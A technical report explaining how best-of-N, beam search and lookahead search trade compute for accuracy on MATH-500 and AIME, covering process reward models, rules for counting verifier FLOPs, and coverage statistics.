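# The compute cost and accuracy of best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search on mathematics benchmarks

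## Sampled solutions, verifiers and the two mathematics benchmarks

Best-of-N sampling, beam search and lookahead search get more correct answers from a language model by using more computation when it answers a question, without further training. A model that fails a mathematics problem on one attempt may well solve it on another, so generating many attempts and choosing among them can help. One model, the generator, writes the attempts, and a second, the verifier, scores them. In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete solutions and the verifier picks one. In beam search, the verifier scores partial solutions after every step, and the generator continues only from the best of them. Lookahead search works like beam search, except that the generator provisionally writes a few steps past each candidate step before the verifier scores it.

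Researchers usually measure the compute these methods use in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic a computation requires in theory, and measure the benefit on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Papers count FLOPs differently, especially the verifier's share, so the same search can appear to use little compute in one paper and a great deal in another.

### Where different solutions come from

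A language model writes text one token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling routine draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1 have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 0.5, and about 63% and 37% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the routine always takes the most likely token, so repeated attempts give the same solution and there are no alternatives to choose from. Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sampled at 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the model, in *ThinkBooster*, a software framework for running such searches and adding up the compute they use.

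Models usually write a solution as a series of steps, which are defined by convention, often as single lines of text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to put each step on a new line so that a program could separate the steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports that a sample of 150 such solutions averaged 7.7 steps each, and that human labellers had marked 11.2% of the steps as errors.

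A single wrong step can make a solution's final answer wrong. The *MATH 500* page from Vals AI, a firm that benchmarks language models, reproduces a model's attempt at the sum 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrote the sum as 3 + (cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°). It then calculated the three squares as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, but added them to get 8 instead of 9. The rest of its working follows correctly from that error, so its final answer was 11 instead of 12.

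A model's pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled solution ends in the right answer. Researchers estimate it for each problem by sampling many solutions and taking the share that are correct, then average over the problems to get a figure for the benchmark. The methods in this report are useful only if their accuracy is higher than pass@1.

### Choosing by vote and choosing by score

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, is the simplest way to choose an answer and needs no verifier. It samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. The right answer needs more votes than any single wrong answer, but not more than half of all votes. If a model reaches the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, more samples make voting more likely to return a wrong answer. With 64 samples, there is a 96% chance that at least one is correct,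 but voting will almost never return the correct answer.

The older kind of verifier, the outcome reward model (ORM), gives one score to a finished solution. Its training data are easy to produce. Researchers sample solutions, compare their final answers with the answer key, and train the model to predict which ones match. But as Lightman and colleagues note, a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is labeled correct.

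A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained one on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. Choosing from up to 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. It beat both an ORM and majority voting, by a margin that widened as the number of samples grew.

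### Training a PRM from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and most later PRMs are trained without them, using a method from *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The method cuts off a model-written solution after some step and has a model finish it from there R times. Each continuation is called a rollout, and its final answer is checked against the key. If c of the R answers are right, the step's "soft" label is c/R, and its "hard" label is 1 if c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, three correct rollouts out of eight give a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. This is repeated for every step of many solutions, and the PRM is trained to predict the labels. The training loss for a label y and a prediction ŷ is the cross-entropy, −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)], which is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true frequency. A PRM trained on soft labels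 therefore estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from this step.

The labels are noisy. Shao and colleagues used hard labels from eight rollouts, so a step from which the model succeeds one time in ten gets the label 0 in 43% of cases (0.9 to the eighth power) and the label 1 in the rest. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used soft labels from 16 rollouts per step, on 16 solutions per training question. At roughly eight steps per solution, that is about 2,000 rollouts for each question.

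A more basic limitation is that the label measures how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, which can differ from whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step scores well if the model usually repairs it later, while a correct step scores badly if it leads to an approach the model usually fails to finish. The score also depends on the model that wrote the rollouts or the labelled solutions. When Snell and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and applied it to solutions by Google's PaLM 2, they found that even best-of-N could easily exploit its mistakes. They suspected that the mismatch between the two models was the cause and switched to rollouts from PaLM 2.

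To compare whole solutions, each solution's step scores must be combined into one number, and the rule used can change which solution ranks higher. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, Shao and colleagues take the lowest, and Snell and colleagues take the last. If one solution scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 on its three steps and another scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the first ranks higher by product (0.49 against 0.36) and by minimum (0.6 against 0.5), but the second ranks higher by last step. Snell and colleagues tried all three rules and got the best results from the last step, which they attribute to their soft labels.

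How much a PRM adds over plain voting varies a good deal. Shao and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem from three generators and chose among them in several ways, with these accuracies on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Generator | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | Votes weighted by PRM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| Llemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
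| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

The last column shows the results of adding up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. This helped slightly in every case here, but Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from a similar combination. The ORM performed almost the same as counting votes for two of the three generators, so using a verifier doesn't guarantee a meaningful improvement.

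### MATH-500 and AIME

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A typical easy problem is to count the different pairs of marbles someone can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the answer is seven. Every solution ends in a boxed answer, so a program can grade it if equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 are treated as equal.

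MATH-500 comes from the work on PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into their training set and kept the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. Later work adopted the same 500. Many search papers don't use the official difficulty levels. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem, sorted the problems by pass@1 and divided them into five equal bins, because these bins were better than the official levels at predicting where extra computation would help. In such papers, "difficulty 5" means that a problem is hard for the particular model that generated the solutions.

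The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is an annual contest for students who do well in an earlier round. Each year there are two versions with 15 problems each, for a total of 30, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Blind guesses are therefore almost never correct, and answers can be compared exactly, which makes votes easy to count. The median contestant has historically solved four to six of the 15 problems, according to Vals AI's *AIME* page. The MATH benchmark includes AIME problems from earlier years and generally rates them level 5.

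### How much of a difference is noise

Each problem is worth 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 and 3.33 on a year's AIME, so a method that gains about three points on AIME has solved one more problem.

If the problems are a random sample of those that could have been set, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy on 30 problems, that is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and a 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction. Pooling two years of AIME reduces the standard error to 6.5 points. On MATH-500, it is 2.2 points at 50% accuracy and 1.7 at 83%. The PRM's 1.6-point lead over voting for DeepSeek-67B, eight problems out of 500, would therefore be weak evidence on its own, but it is more believable because the other two generators also show a lead.

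That formula overstates the uncertainty when two methods are compared on the same problems, since an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores. The remaining noise comes from sampling solutions. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, the variance of its score from run to run is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by n², and problems that it always or never solves contribute nothing. Smirnov and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, three times with one solution per problem. It averaged 75.6% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and 64.4% on AIME 2025 with a standard deviation of 6.2. Running a model more often reduces this noise, which is why Vals AI runs each model eight times, but it doesn't make the 30 problems more representative.

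### Saturation, and why the experiments use small models

In 2021, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH scored 6.9%. They extrapolated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of a student who disliked mathematics. Smirnov and colleagues have since found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, scores 83.2% on MATH-500 with a single solution per problem.

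The strongest models score close to the maximum on both benchmarks. On Vals AI's MATH-500 table of January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro leads with 96.4%, ahead of Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%. On its AIME table of April 2026, which combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 98.13%, or nine failures in 480 attempts (eight runs of 60 problems). Vals AI has since retired both benchmarks as saturated, so models released later in the year do not appear. Top scores on the newer AIME 2026 exam are also close to the maximum. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page, which collects scores from other sources, including developers' own model cards, had a top score of 99.2% in November 2026.

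Scores this high also depend on who grades them. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page gives GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 99.4% and OpenAI's o3 99.2%, while Vals AI reports 96.0% and 94.6%. The differences amount to 17 and 23 problems on the same set of 500. Prompts, model settings and the program that reads the boxed answer could all contribute. Memorisation may also inflate the scores, since the MATH problems have been public for years. Lightman and colleagues expected any such leak to raise all methods' scores similarly and leave comparisons between them mostly intact. That seems broadly right, but search cannot improve accuracy on problems the generator has already memorised.

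A model with 96.4% accuracy fails 18 of 500 problems, so even a perfect search could add only 3.6 percentage points. Researchers who study search therefore pick generators that still fail often. Snell and colleagues chose a version of PaLM 2 partly because it had not saturated MATH. Smirnov and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and the stronger Qwen3-8B on AIME, and left out pairings of model and benchmark that were too easy.

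The methods also require different levels of access to the model. Best-of-N and majority voting need only finished solutions, which any commercial service will supply. Beam search needs the generator to continue a partial solution, which many hosted models do not allow. Some scoring methods also need the model's token probabilities or internal states. Calculating FLOPs requires the number of parameters, which the developers of the leading closed models generally do not disclose. Sampling 256 solutions to each of 500 problems produces 128,000 solutions for a single setting of a single method, which is affordable with a 7-billion-parameter model but less so with a frontier model.

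## How theoretical FLOPs are counted

A language model needs roughly 2 × P × T floating-point operations to process T tokens, where P is its number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Nearly every FLOP count for a search starts from this formula. The totals run into the trillions, so papers usually give them in TFLOPs (10¹² operations). In the search literature this unit measures the total amount of arithmetic, although chip makers use almost the same abbreviation for operations per second.

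### One multiplication and one addition per weight

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes it through several matrices in every layer. To produce one number of the output, it multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the product to a running total. With weights 2 and 3 and inputs 4 and 5, the total goes from 0 to 8 to 23, which takes two multiplications and two additions. Each weight therefore takes two operations per token, so matrices with P weights (parameters) in total take 2P. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn uses this to calculate that a model with 69.35 billion parameters needs 142 TFLOPs to read 1,024 tokens.

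*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is the usual reference for the formula. It also gives 6 operations per parameter per token for training, which adds a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Search uses only forward passes, so its factor is 2.

Papers differ on whether P includes the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* leaves it out, while others include it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring it can bias estimates for small models, where the table is a larger share of the weights.

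Suppose the generator and the verifier have 7 billion parameters each, the prompt has 100 tokens, and a solution has 12 steps of 50 tokens each. Each model uses 14 billion operations (14 GFLOPs) per token. The prompt and solution together have 700 tokens, so the generator uses 9.8 TFLOPs for one solution.

### Prompt processing, generation and the KV cache

That figure assumes that the generator processes each token only once. Every new token depends on all the tokens before it, but the generator can reuse the intermediate results stored for them in the KV cache.

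Attention is the part of a transformer that uses earlier text. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value to mix in. An earlier token's key and value depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay the same as the solution grows. The model can therefore store them and compute only the new token's vectors.

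Without the cache, the generator in the example would process 100 tokens to write the first new one, 101 to write the second, and so on up to 699. That adds up to 239,700 tokens and about 3,360 TFLOPs, instead of 9.8.

With the cache, the work has two phases. In prompt processing, or prefill, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and fills the cache. In generation, or decoding, it produces one token at a time. Finn describes both phases in *How fast can an LLM go?* and notes that prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. A token requires about the same number of FLOPs in either phase, though the time per token can differ greatly.

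Samples that share a prompt can share its cache, so Smirnov and colleagues count the prompt once per problem, however many solutions the generator writes. In the example, eight solutions would take 100 + 8 × 600 = 4,900 tokens, or 68.6 TFLOPs, compared with 78.4 TFLOPs if the generator processed the prompt eight times.

A verifier that only returns a score reads the solution in a single forward pass, so nearly all its work is prompt processing. Reading a solution is much faster than generating it but takes just as much arithmetic. A 7-billion-parameter verifier needs 9.8 TFLOPs to read the example solution, the same as the generator needed to write it.

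### Checking the formula against published totals

Smirnov and colleagues use 2 × P × T, so their totals can be converted back into tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used 5,133 TFLOPs to produce one solution to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, or 10.27 per problem. That implies about 675 tokens per problem if they used the model's full 7.6 billion parameters, and 733 if they rounded to 7 billion. Both are plausible lengths for a prompt and a written-out solution, and the example's 700 tokens fall between them.

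In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) report that their smaller generator, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, wrote an average of 587 tokens per problem across five reasoning benchmarks. Their FLOP totals imply prompts of roughly 100 tokens. The generator's MATH solutions averaged 8.4 steps, so the 12 steps in the example are on the high side for MATH-500, though not unusual.

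AIME solutions are far longer because the models that researchers use on AIME usually write out long reasoning before they answer. Smirnov and colleagues report a total of 221 TFLOPs per problem for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, which corresponds to about 13,800 tokens.

### Attention in long solutions

At such lengths, 2 × P × T leaves out a substantial amount of computation. It counts operations that involve weights, but attention also multiplies queries by keys and mixes values without using weights. If these vectors each have a total width of d, each layer needs 2d operations to compare the new token with one earlier token, and another 2d to mix in that token's value. A token at position L therefore adds 4 × layers × d × L operations to the 2P. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses this formula. Over a text of T tokens, the average position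 is about T/2, so the average token adds 2 × layers × d × T operations, which is the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a realistic example. One of its generators, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 1,536, and is allowed 16,384 tokens per solution on AIME and similar contests. Over a full-length solution, the weights account for 49.1 TFLOPs, or 3 billion operations per token. Attention adds 2 × 28 × 1,536 × 16,384, or about 1.4 billion, operations per token on average, for another 23 TFLOPs in total, an increase of 47%. By the last token, attention requires almost as many operations as the weights. For a 700-token solution, it would add only 2%.

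Wang and colleagues drop the attention term because the width is greater than a twelfth of the context length. It is only slightly greater than that threshold, which is 1,365 for a context length of 16,384. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* requires the width to be *much* greater than a twelfth of the context length. In a transformer with the proportions assumed there, attention takes as much compute as the weights when the width equals the threshold, so the attention term is not negligible when the width is only slightly above it.

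Leaving out attention causes less error for larger models. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws*, if models keep the same ratio of width to depth, attention's compute relative to that of the weights is inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, so a model eight times larger has half the relative compute. Scaling the 47% figure this way suggests that attention would add roughly a fifth to a quarter for Qwen3-8B on a 13,800-token AIME solution. The omission has little effect on comparisons between methods that use the same model and write solutions of similar length, since both totals are too low by about the same factor. It matters more when one method writes a few long solutions and the other writes many short ones.

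*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure, with attention accounting for 10 to 1,000 times as much of the total as the weights once outputs exceed 4,096 tokens. That total includes memory access for the KV cache, converted into equivalent operations, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary FLOP count.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, called experts, in its layers and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, P is the number of active parameters, the ones a given token uses. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so Wang and colleagues count 1,212 TFLOPs for a 16,384-token solution. Using the total parameter count would give about 22,000 TFLOPs, 18 times too many.

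Sadhukhan and colleagues point out that activating fewer parameters does not reduce the compute used by attention. Attention therefore makes up a larger share of the total in these models, and 2 × P × T is less accurate for long solutions.

### Three rules for charging a verifier

Researchers broadly agree on how to count the generator's FLOPs, apart from the attention term, but not on how to count the verifier's. Published papers use three rules for the verifier. If the 7-billion-parameter verifier scores the example solution after each of its 12 steps, these rules give FLOP counts that differ by a factor of more than 400.

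*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of beam search that can check solutions less often than at every step. Its general formula counts 2αP FLOPs per verifier call, where P is the verifier's parameter count and α depends on the verifier. The appendix sets α to 1 because the verifier outputs a single score. Each score then takes as many FLOPs as processing one token, so 12 scores take 0.17 TFLOPs.

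Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the number of prompt and generated tokens by the combined parameters of the generator and verifier. This counts each token once, which assumes that the verifier has its own KV cache and processes only the 50 new tokens after each step. By the end, the verifier has processed 700 tokens, using 9.8 TFLOPs.

Smirnov and colleagues count the full input of each call to the verifier, so the whole prefix is counted again every time a step is scored. In the example, the verifier reads 150 tokens after the first step, 200 after the second and 700 after the last. The total over all steps is 5,100 tokens, or 71.4 TFLOPs.

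The next table gives the verifier's cost for the example solution and for one with 24 steps of the same length.

| Rule | Tokens charged, 12 steps | TFLOPs, 12 steps | Tokens charged, 24 steps | TFLOPs, 24 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token per score | 12 | 0.17 | 24 | 0.34 |
| Every token once | 700 | 9.8 | 1,300 | 18.2 |
| Whole prefix at every score | 5,100 | 71.4 | 17,400 | 243.6 |

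The number of tokens a verifier rereads grows with the square of the number of steps. If it starts from the beginning at each step, it reads S × p + t × S(S + 1)/2 tokens for a prompt of p tokens and S steps of t tokens each. Doubling the number of steps from 12 to 24 multiplies the total by 3.4, and the factor approaches 4 when the prompt is short compared with the solution. A verifier that scores a 13,800-token AIME solution this way at 100 evenly spaced points reads about 700,000 tokens.

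When the verifier rereads earlier steps, the number of tokens it reads also depends on how finely the software divides the text. If the example solution's 600 tokens were split into 24 steps of 25 tokens, the verifier would read 9,900 tokens instead of 5,100. Under the read-once rule, it would still read 700.

### Which rule is defensible

The one-token rule omits the compute for the verifier's input. A verifier produces its score from the vector of a single token, usually the last one, and that vector depends through attention on the keys and values of every earlier token. A separate verifier has to compute those keys and values with its own weights, so it must process every token at least once. In the example, the one-token rule leaves out 98% of this minimum compute.

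Wang and colleagues use the same rule in their FLOP appendix, and their conclusion about the overhead of search depends on it. They split solutions into blocks of 4,096 tokens and score each block with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer. A 16,384-token solution therefore gets at most four scores. They calculate the value model's compute as 2 × 1.5 billion × 4, or 12 GFLOPs. This is 0.024% of the 49.1 TFLOPs used by the 1.5-billion-parameter generator, so they conclude that search adds negligible overhead compared with majority voting.

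The value model is a separately trained network, as large as the generator. Reading the full solution once would take it another 49.1 TFLOPs, an overhead of about 100%. If it reread the solution from the beginning at each block, it would read 40,960 tokens in total and use 123 TFLOPs. The appendix also lists 56 GFLOPs for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs that Wang and colleagues tested as alternatives. Reading the solution once with one of those would take 229 TFLOPs, more than four times what the generator uses.

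This weakens their finding that search matches the accuracy of majority voting with fewer FLOPs. When the generator and value model are the same size, search saves FLOPs only if it needs fewer than half as many generations as voting. The problem is smaller for their larger generators. The same value model would add about 11% to the FLOPs of a 14-billion-parameter generator.

Under the one-token rule, beam search also appears to use about as much compute as best-of-N, even though it calls the verifier far more often. For 64 generations per MATH-500 problem, Chen and colleagues list compute figures of 12,010 for beam search and 11,952 for best-of-N, a difference of 0.5%.

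The rule is close to correct when the verifier can use the generator's cache. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a verifier by adding a small set of trained weights to the generator. To score a text, the system switches on these weights and processes one extra "verify token", which attends to the keys and values the generator has already stored. The researchers estimate that this takes about 5,000 times fewer FLOPs than rereading a text of around 5,000 tokens, and they report that the verifier's accuracy matches that of ordinary PRMs on MATH and AIME. The verifiers that Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used were separate models and could not use the generator's cache.

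A verifier can also use little compute because it is much smaller than the generator and reads only part of each solution. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted the verifier's full forward pass, including attention, and still found that it added only 2% to the FLOPs used for generation. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on average, and scoring them took 4.1 × 10¹⁴. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with the generator's 32 billion, and they removed the generator's reasoning from each solution before scoring it. A 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes a critique of each solution used 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, more than generation did.

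Counting every reread makes sense if the aim is to record what a particular program computed, because ordinary PRM software often does reread. Kuang and colleagues describe existing PRMs as processing the entire text from scratch at each call. But the resulting total is a poor measure of what a search method inherently requires, because a verifier with a cache would return the same scores without the repeated work. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that their totals do not account for prefix caching, in which serving software reuses the cache when a new input begins with text the model has already processed. They also treat the two models unequally, assuming that the generator reuses the prompt's cache but counting the verifier's full input every time.

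Counting every token once is the best basis for comparing methods. It gives the minimum arithmetic a separate verifier needs, and it does not change with the software or the way the software splits solutions into steps. A real run can use much more. Fadeeva and colleagues state that their totals are estimates, not measurements of their implementation.

In best-of-N, the verifier processes each solution only after it is finished, and a PRM can score all 12 steps in that single pass. The read-once and reread rules therefore both give 9.8 TFLOPs in the example. The choice of rule changes the FLOP count only for beam search and lookahead search.

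### Counting generations or tokens instead

Many papers report compute as a number of generations. With a budget of 64 generations, best-of-N samples 64 full solutions, and beam search samples 64 candidates at every step. Wang and colleagues note that the generator writes roughly the same number of tokens either way, which makes the number of generations a convenient unit for comparing methods that use the same generator on the same benchmark.

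The number of generations is a poor unit for comparing compute across benchmarks or models. In the figures from Smirnov and colleagues, one generation takes about 10 TFLOPs on MATH-500 and 221 TFLOPs on AIME 2024, even though the two generators are similar in size. A generation from a 14-billion-parameter model also takes about nine times as much compute as one of the same length from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The count also excludes the verifier's compute.

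Counting tokens accounts for length and works well when only one model is used. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* measures the overhead of repeatedly interrupting a model to ask for a provisional answer. The interruptions increased the token count by 45% to 85% and FLOPs by 43% to 83%, so either measure would have led to the same conclusion.

Token counts understate compute when a large verifier is used. Fadeeva and colleagues sampled 25 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and chose the answer either by majority vote or by a vote weighted by the scores of a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Both methods generated about 14,800 tokens per problem. Majority voting used 44.6 TFLOPs, while the weighted vote used 253.1, nearly six times as much, because the much larger PRM also processed every token. When they replaced the PRM with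 a 19-million-parameter probe that takes the generator's internal states as input, the weighted vote used 49.0 TFLOPs, compared with 48.4 for majority voting in that set of runs.

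## Best-of-N sampling

Compute is easier to estimate for best-of-N than for the other two search methods, because the verifier does not influence what the generator writes. It scores the N independent solutions only after they are finished, and the program returns the highest-scoring solution's final answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) credits Cobbe and colleagues with the standard form, in which a trained outcome verifier ranks sampled solutions to mathematics problems.

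The weighted vote, which adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer, can give a different result from the same scores. Suppose six solutions to a problem end in three different answers:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.6, 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

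Majority voting returns 11, best-of-N returns 8, and the weighted vote returns 12. A single wrong solution with a very high score can make best-of-N return the wrong answer, but it often loses a weighted vote. Best-of-N and the weighted vote use the same amount of compute, since both need one score per solution.

### The cost of each candidate

Let the generator have G parameters and the verifier V, and let the prompt have a tokens and each solution b tokens. If the generator processes the prompt once, and the verifier reads the prompt and solution together once per candidate, the total is

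2G(a + Nb) + 2VN(a + b).

Compute grows in proportion to N, except for the generator's single pass over the prompt. In the worked example, both models have 7 billion parameters, the prompt has 100 tokens and each solution has 600. With N = 16, the generator uses 135.8 TFLOPs to process 9,700 tokens, and the verifier uses 156.8 TFLOPs to process 11,200. The verifier uses slightly more here only because it processes the prompt again with every solution. The total is 292.6 TFLOPs, so adding a verifier as large as the generator roughly doubles the compute. Each further candidate adds 18.2 TFLOPs.

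Majority voting doesn't use a verifier, so it can generate 34 solutions with 292.6 TFLOPs. A fair test of best-of-16 in this example therefore compares it with a vote over 34 solutions, not 16. With a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, scoring takes only 33.6 TFLOPs, and the equivalent vote is over 20 solutions.

### Coverage

No verifier can pick a correct solution that the generator never wrote, so coverage is an upper limit on accuracy. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is therefore

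1 − (1 − p)^N.

A problem with p = 0.3 has 76% coverage after four samples. One with p = 0.02 has 28% after 16, 73% after 64 and 99% after 256. Solving the formula for N shows that 95% coverage takes 9 samples at p = 0.3 and 149 at p = 0.02. For small p, 95% coverage takes about 3/p samples.

Researchers do not know p, so they estimate coverage from samples. If c of n solutions are correct, they calculate the chance that k solutions drawn at random from the n include at least one correct one. This is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *TailSFT* (2026) uses this estimator for AIME and MATH-500. With two correct solutions out of 16, the estimate for k = 4 is 45%. Putting p = 2/16 into the coverage formula instead gives 41%, because that shortcut underestimates coverage on average.

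Some problems remain unsolved even with very large N. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model, sampled 1,024 times per question, produced at least one correct answer on 27 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 23 of 30 in AIME 2025. Even these figures may overstate how many problems the model can solve. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in a thousand attempts is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

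Small changes in coverage with this many samples can also be due to chance. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model's coverage of AIME 2024 fell from 27 problems to 25. In 1,024 attempts at each of the two problems it no longer solved, the original model had answered one correctly three times and the other once. If a problem's true success rate is 1 in 1,024, another 1,024 attempts will produce no correct answer 37% of the time.

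### Why each doubling tends to bring less

On a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. Benchmark averages improve much more slowly. If every MATH-500 problem had p = 0.66, four samples would give 98.7% coverage. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) lists a model with an average pass@1 of 66.0% whose coverage at four samples was only 76.6%. The table below gives its full MATH-500 results, with an AIME 2024 example from the same work, in per cent:

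| Benchmark | N = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.5 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

Doubling N mainly helps problems whose p is near 1/N, because easy problems reach almost full coverage within a few samples and coverage barely rises on very hard ones. The gain therefore depends on how many problems have p in that range. On MATH-500, the gain per doubling falls from 6.2 points to 1.2. On AIME 2024, where more problems are hard for the model, it stays near five points for four doublings before dropping to 3.2. Even if the gain per doubling were constant, the gain per FLOP would fall, because each doubling adds twice as much compute as the one before. In the worked example, going from one candidate to two adds 18.2 TFLOPs, while going from 32 to 64 adds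 582.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the usual shape of these curves. Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of samples N, but if enough problems have success rates close to zero, the average failure rate follows a power law. Roughly, the problems still unsolved after N samples are those with a per-sample success rate p below 1/N. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share is proportional to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, every doubling of N removes 19% of the remaining failures. The paper found such a distribution for Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 MATH problems. The MATH-500 row above flattens faster than a power law, since the first doubling removes 18% of failures and the last only 7%. This suggests that the model almost never solves some of the problems.

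### Why accuracy falls short of coverage

A correct candidate is useful only if the verifier gives it the top score. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends separately reporting conditional selection accuracy, which is how often the method returns a correct answer when at least one candidate is correct. Overall accuracy is this rate multiplied by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate.

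In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of MATH problems at least once with 100 samples per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the voting or reward-model method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy. Among the problems solved at least once, the share for which that method selected a correct answer therefore fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy rose so little because the problems solved only with more samples had very few correct solutions for a selection method to find.

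*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Best-of-N succeeds only if the correct one scores higher. At p = 0.02 and N = 64, there is typically one correct solution and 63 wrong ones. Suppose the verifier gives a correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a lone correct solution gets the highest of the 64 scores only about 32% of the time.

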